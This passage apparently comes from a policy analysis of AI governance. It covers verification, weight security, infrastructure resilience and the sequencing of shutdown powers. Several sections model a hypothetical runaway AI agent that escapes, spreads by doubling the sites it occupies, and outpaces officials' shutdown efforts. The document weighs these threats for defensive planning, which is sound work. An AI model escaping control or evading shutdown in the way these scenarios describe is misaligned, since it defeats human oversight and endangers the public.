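Joint research on verification could produce tools that both sides trust, because each would know how the tools work. One side could still hide a backdoor in them, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. One model is the work American and Soviet scientists did together on methods for checking nuclear agreements, through projects such as the Joint Verification Experiment, while their governments remained rivals.

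The best objection is that the same research can supply surveillance tools, such as the proofs that could expose newsrooms holding leaked documents. Once scientists publish a method, no government can make it secret again. Funders can reduce the danger by choosing methods that reveal only a few narrow facts. For example, research on counting large training runs is less dangerous than research on reading every user's work. But a government that wants to learn more can pay for its own research, so careful funding does not replace legal limits.

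### Protection of model weights

Developers protect model weights by limiting who can reach them, encrypting the files and preventing large transfers out of a data center. Good protection helps against several dangers, since a runaway AI system, a criminal and a foreign spy all have to get the files out. For example, if thieves had a 10 percent chance of stealing a model each year, the chance of a theft within five years would be 41 percent. Cutting the yearly chance to 2 percent would reduce the five-year chance to about 10 percent.

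Companies keep the details of their defenses secret, but they could agree on common standards. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to international cryptography standards, which countries worked on together while building their own secure versions. They suggest joint research on hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that guard keys and data) and on ways for outsiders to check a developer's security without seeing its model weights.

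Protecting models from spies can also help states race in secret. A state whose spies cannot reach a rival's models will know less about how advanced they are. A leading state can also expect to keep what it wins, which makes winning more valuable. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two blocs, a more valuable victory makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

Leaving models easy to steal is a poor alternative. States could instead pair protection with proof of what developers are doing behind it, such as verified limits on the size of training runs. People who fear a gradual loss of control will also worry that securing weights keeps advanced AI in a few companies. Governments can partly address this by requiring strong protection only for models that could do catastrophic harm and letting developers release the rest.

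### Resilience of essential services

A resilient hospital, bank or power company can keep working when its AI fails because it has paper procedures, spare equipment, staff who practice without AI, and contracts with more than one supplier. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is quickly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology works on some of the weakest points, including operators of life-saving services that cannot afford much cybersecurity.

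Resilience helps in every scenario and makes shutdown powers more useful. Suppose a runaway AI system would do 100 units of harm, and stopping all the AI in a region would do 30 because hospitals and payment systems depend on it. Officials would gain by ordering the shutdown only if they were more than 30 percent sure of the danger. If backup procedures cut the harm from a shutdown to 6 units, that threshold would fall to 6 percent, and a shutdown prompted by a false alarm would do a fifth as much damage. Backup procedures would also give a foreign government less leverage if it threatened to stop the country's chips.

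But a state that can withstand a shutdown also has less to lose by causing one. If State B in the earlier illustration had prepared its hospitals and banks and State A had not, B could halt both countries' chips with little harm to itself. This is the best objection to resilience, and the remedy is for rivals to prepare at a similar pace and share what they learn about civilian services.

The backup generators in the Brown study show why governments should choose carefully which facilities to make resilient. A hospital should keep running when the grid fails, and a data center that supports it may need to as well. A site that trains experimental AI does not need to, and backup power would make it harder for authorities to shut down.

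### What to build first

Since nobody knows which scenario is coming, governments should begin with the parts that they can most easily undo and attach conditions to the rest. A reasonable order would be:

1. **Start now.** Name the people who answer an incident channel, agree on definitions, hold exercises and restore manual procedures in essential services. These steps create almost no power over anyone.
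2. **Add national powers with limits.** Give officials graduated restrictions and a means of stopping domestic systems, with court review and an expiry date.
3. **Test verification where little is secret.** Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could demonstrate methods for verifying computing.
4. **Strengthen weight protection and transparency together.** The most dangerous models need protection at once, but states should not perfect their secrecy and leave the checks for later.
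5. **Leave joint shutdown powers until last.** Rivals would first need switches on equal shares of their compute, tested verification and an agreed voting rule.

Rasser proposes a similar progression for American allies. They would first recognize each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and only much later align their export controls. An existing network of ten governments that work on measuring and evaluating AI could be the starting point. Each stage would be useful even if the next never happened, so an ally could join without committing to the whole plan.

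Starting with reversible steps lets a government learn more before it commits. In the first illustration, a government that gives a fast takeover a 50 percent chance expects a value of 2 from national capacity and 1.5 from the joint shutdown power. Suppose it builds national capacity and adds the joint power only if clear signs of a fast takeover appear. If the signs always appear in time, it scores 6 in a takeover and 1 otherwise, for an expected value of 3.5. If they appear in time in only half of takeovers, the expected value is 2.75. Waiting is better than committing to either option at the start, as long as there is some chance of timely warning.

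The calculation assumes that the joint power will be ready when the signs appear. Hardware takes years to develop and spread, so engineers would have to start research early even if governments postponed deciding whether to install it. Putting dormant switches into chips now would save time, but it would also confirm fears Chinese officials have expressed about hidden controls. Published designs and test devices are a safer way to prepare because foreign buyers do not depend on them.

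### Are the safe investments too weak?

The main argument against this approach is that safe preparations may be useless in a fast takeover. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a case in which an AI system gains power very quickly and people notice too late. It says faster shutdown mechanisms might be "a minor palliative", and that the only real remedy is to anticipate the danger and build cautiously. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power will probably fail if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

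The value of a faster response depends on how quickly a runaway agent spreads. Suppose it starts at one site and doubles the number of sites it occupies every 12 hours. Officials would have to stop it at 8 sites if they acted after 36 hours, 64 after three days, and more than 16,000 after a week. Exercises and clear legal powers could easily cut their response time from three days to 36 hours. But if the agent doubles its sites every hour, it passes 16,000 in 14 hours, and no realistic improvement in procedure would let officials stop it in time.

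If national capacity is that weak, its score for a fast takeover might be 1 instead of 3. Public declarations would then be the best choice under minimax regret, and the joint shutdown power would have the highest expected value if the probability of a fast takeover were above 47 percent. So the objection changes the ranking for many people who consider a fast takeover likely but far from certain.

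However, an agent that moves too fast for national officials may also move too fast for a joint shutdown. Most chips with three-day licenses would still be running after six hours, and chips without the switch would not stop at all. If the joint power's score in a fast takeover also fell, from 6 to 3, the joint power would have the highest expected value only above 78 percent. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, examined three more drastic ways of fighting a rogue AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools sent to hunt it. He found that existing tools may not be effective.

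People who expect a very fast takeover thus gain most from preventing the escape, through better protection of weights, stricter tests before release and slower development of the most dangerous systems. They may still reasonably want a joint shutdown power soon. With the original scores, a government that puts the chance of fast takeover at 80 percent and thinks more than a third of takeovers would come without warning should build the joint power now rather than wait for clear signs. But it could not build this power alone, and a rival that put the chance at 30 percent would expect the shutdown power to do slightly more harm than good.
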